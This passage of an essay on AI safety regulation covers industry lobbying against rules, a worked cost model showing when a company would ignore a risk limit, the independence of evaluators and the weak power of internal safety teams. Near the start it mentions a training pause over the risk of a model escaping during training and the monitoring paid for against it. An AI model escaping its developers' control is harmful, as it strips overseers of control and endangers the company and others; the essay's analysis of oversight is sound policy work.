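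刘 also reports that some people online suspected the pause was marketing, or worried that companies would start to blame safety when a training run was going badly. Outsiders had no way to check, because OpenAI alone decided when its systems were secure enough to resume.

The pause is also weak evidence of how companies treat risks to other people. A model that escapes during training threatens the company's computers, secrets and legal position, so OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to pay for monitoring.

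### Paying to change the rules

A company that faces a costly rule can also spend money on changing it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied, dropping some of its safety and liability provisions from the final version. Anthropic says it has been promoting the ideas in its draft bill to federal and state lawmakers since June 2026. Hashim and colleagues cite an analysis by their own publication, *Transformer*, which found that AI money in the 2028 elections would far exceed what the industry's campaigns spent on the 2026 midterms.

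For the invented company, a 1% risk limit raises costs by $81 million per release, or by $381 million if the rule also delays the launch by three months. Lobbying that lowered the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points would therefore be worth between $8 million and $38 million for a single release, and several times that for a company with several releases planned. This spending would not make any model safer, and a strict proposal could even reduce safety spending for a while if companies paid for the lobbying out of the same policy and safety budgets.

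Some lobbying supports stricter rules. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. Individual researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have spoken in favor of California's new bills. So a rise in total lobbying wouldn't by itself show that companies were spending money to get weaker rules.

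### Evaluators without staff or power

Most of the proposals depend on evaluators who test a model and report what they find. How much a company spends in response depends on how likely the evaluators are to find a problem and on what happens if they do.

Suppose the invented company considers ignoring the 1% limit, which would save it $81 million. If evaluators discover this, the government blocks the model until the company has done the missing work. That costs the company the $81 million after all, plus $300 million in profit from a three-month delay. Ignoring the limit is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above

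81 ÷ 381 ≈ 21%

If the evaluators have enough staff to examine only one model in ten properly, the expected cost of ignoring the limit is about $38 million, and the company will ignore it. If they examine every model but the government can fine the company only $1 million, the company will ignore the limit even though it is certain to be caught. The evaluators need both enough staff to find problems and a regulator with the power to block the release.

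Evaluators also need to be independent. Under Anthropic's draft, they could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. A company could still hire another evaluator after a bad report. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Boeing employees who checked the company's aircraft for the FAA felt similar pressure.

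The White House's AI task force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. This will probably lead to some new safety spending even without a law. It will affect the models more if an unfavorable audit can delay a release.

Safety staff inside the companies can also lack the power to stop a release. The AI Safety Index recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override the company's safety advisory group. It also reported that it was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without top executives' agreement. A law that made these companies hire more safety staff would raise their spending, but managers could still release a model against the staff's advice.
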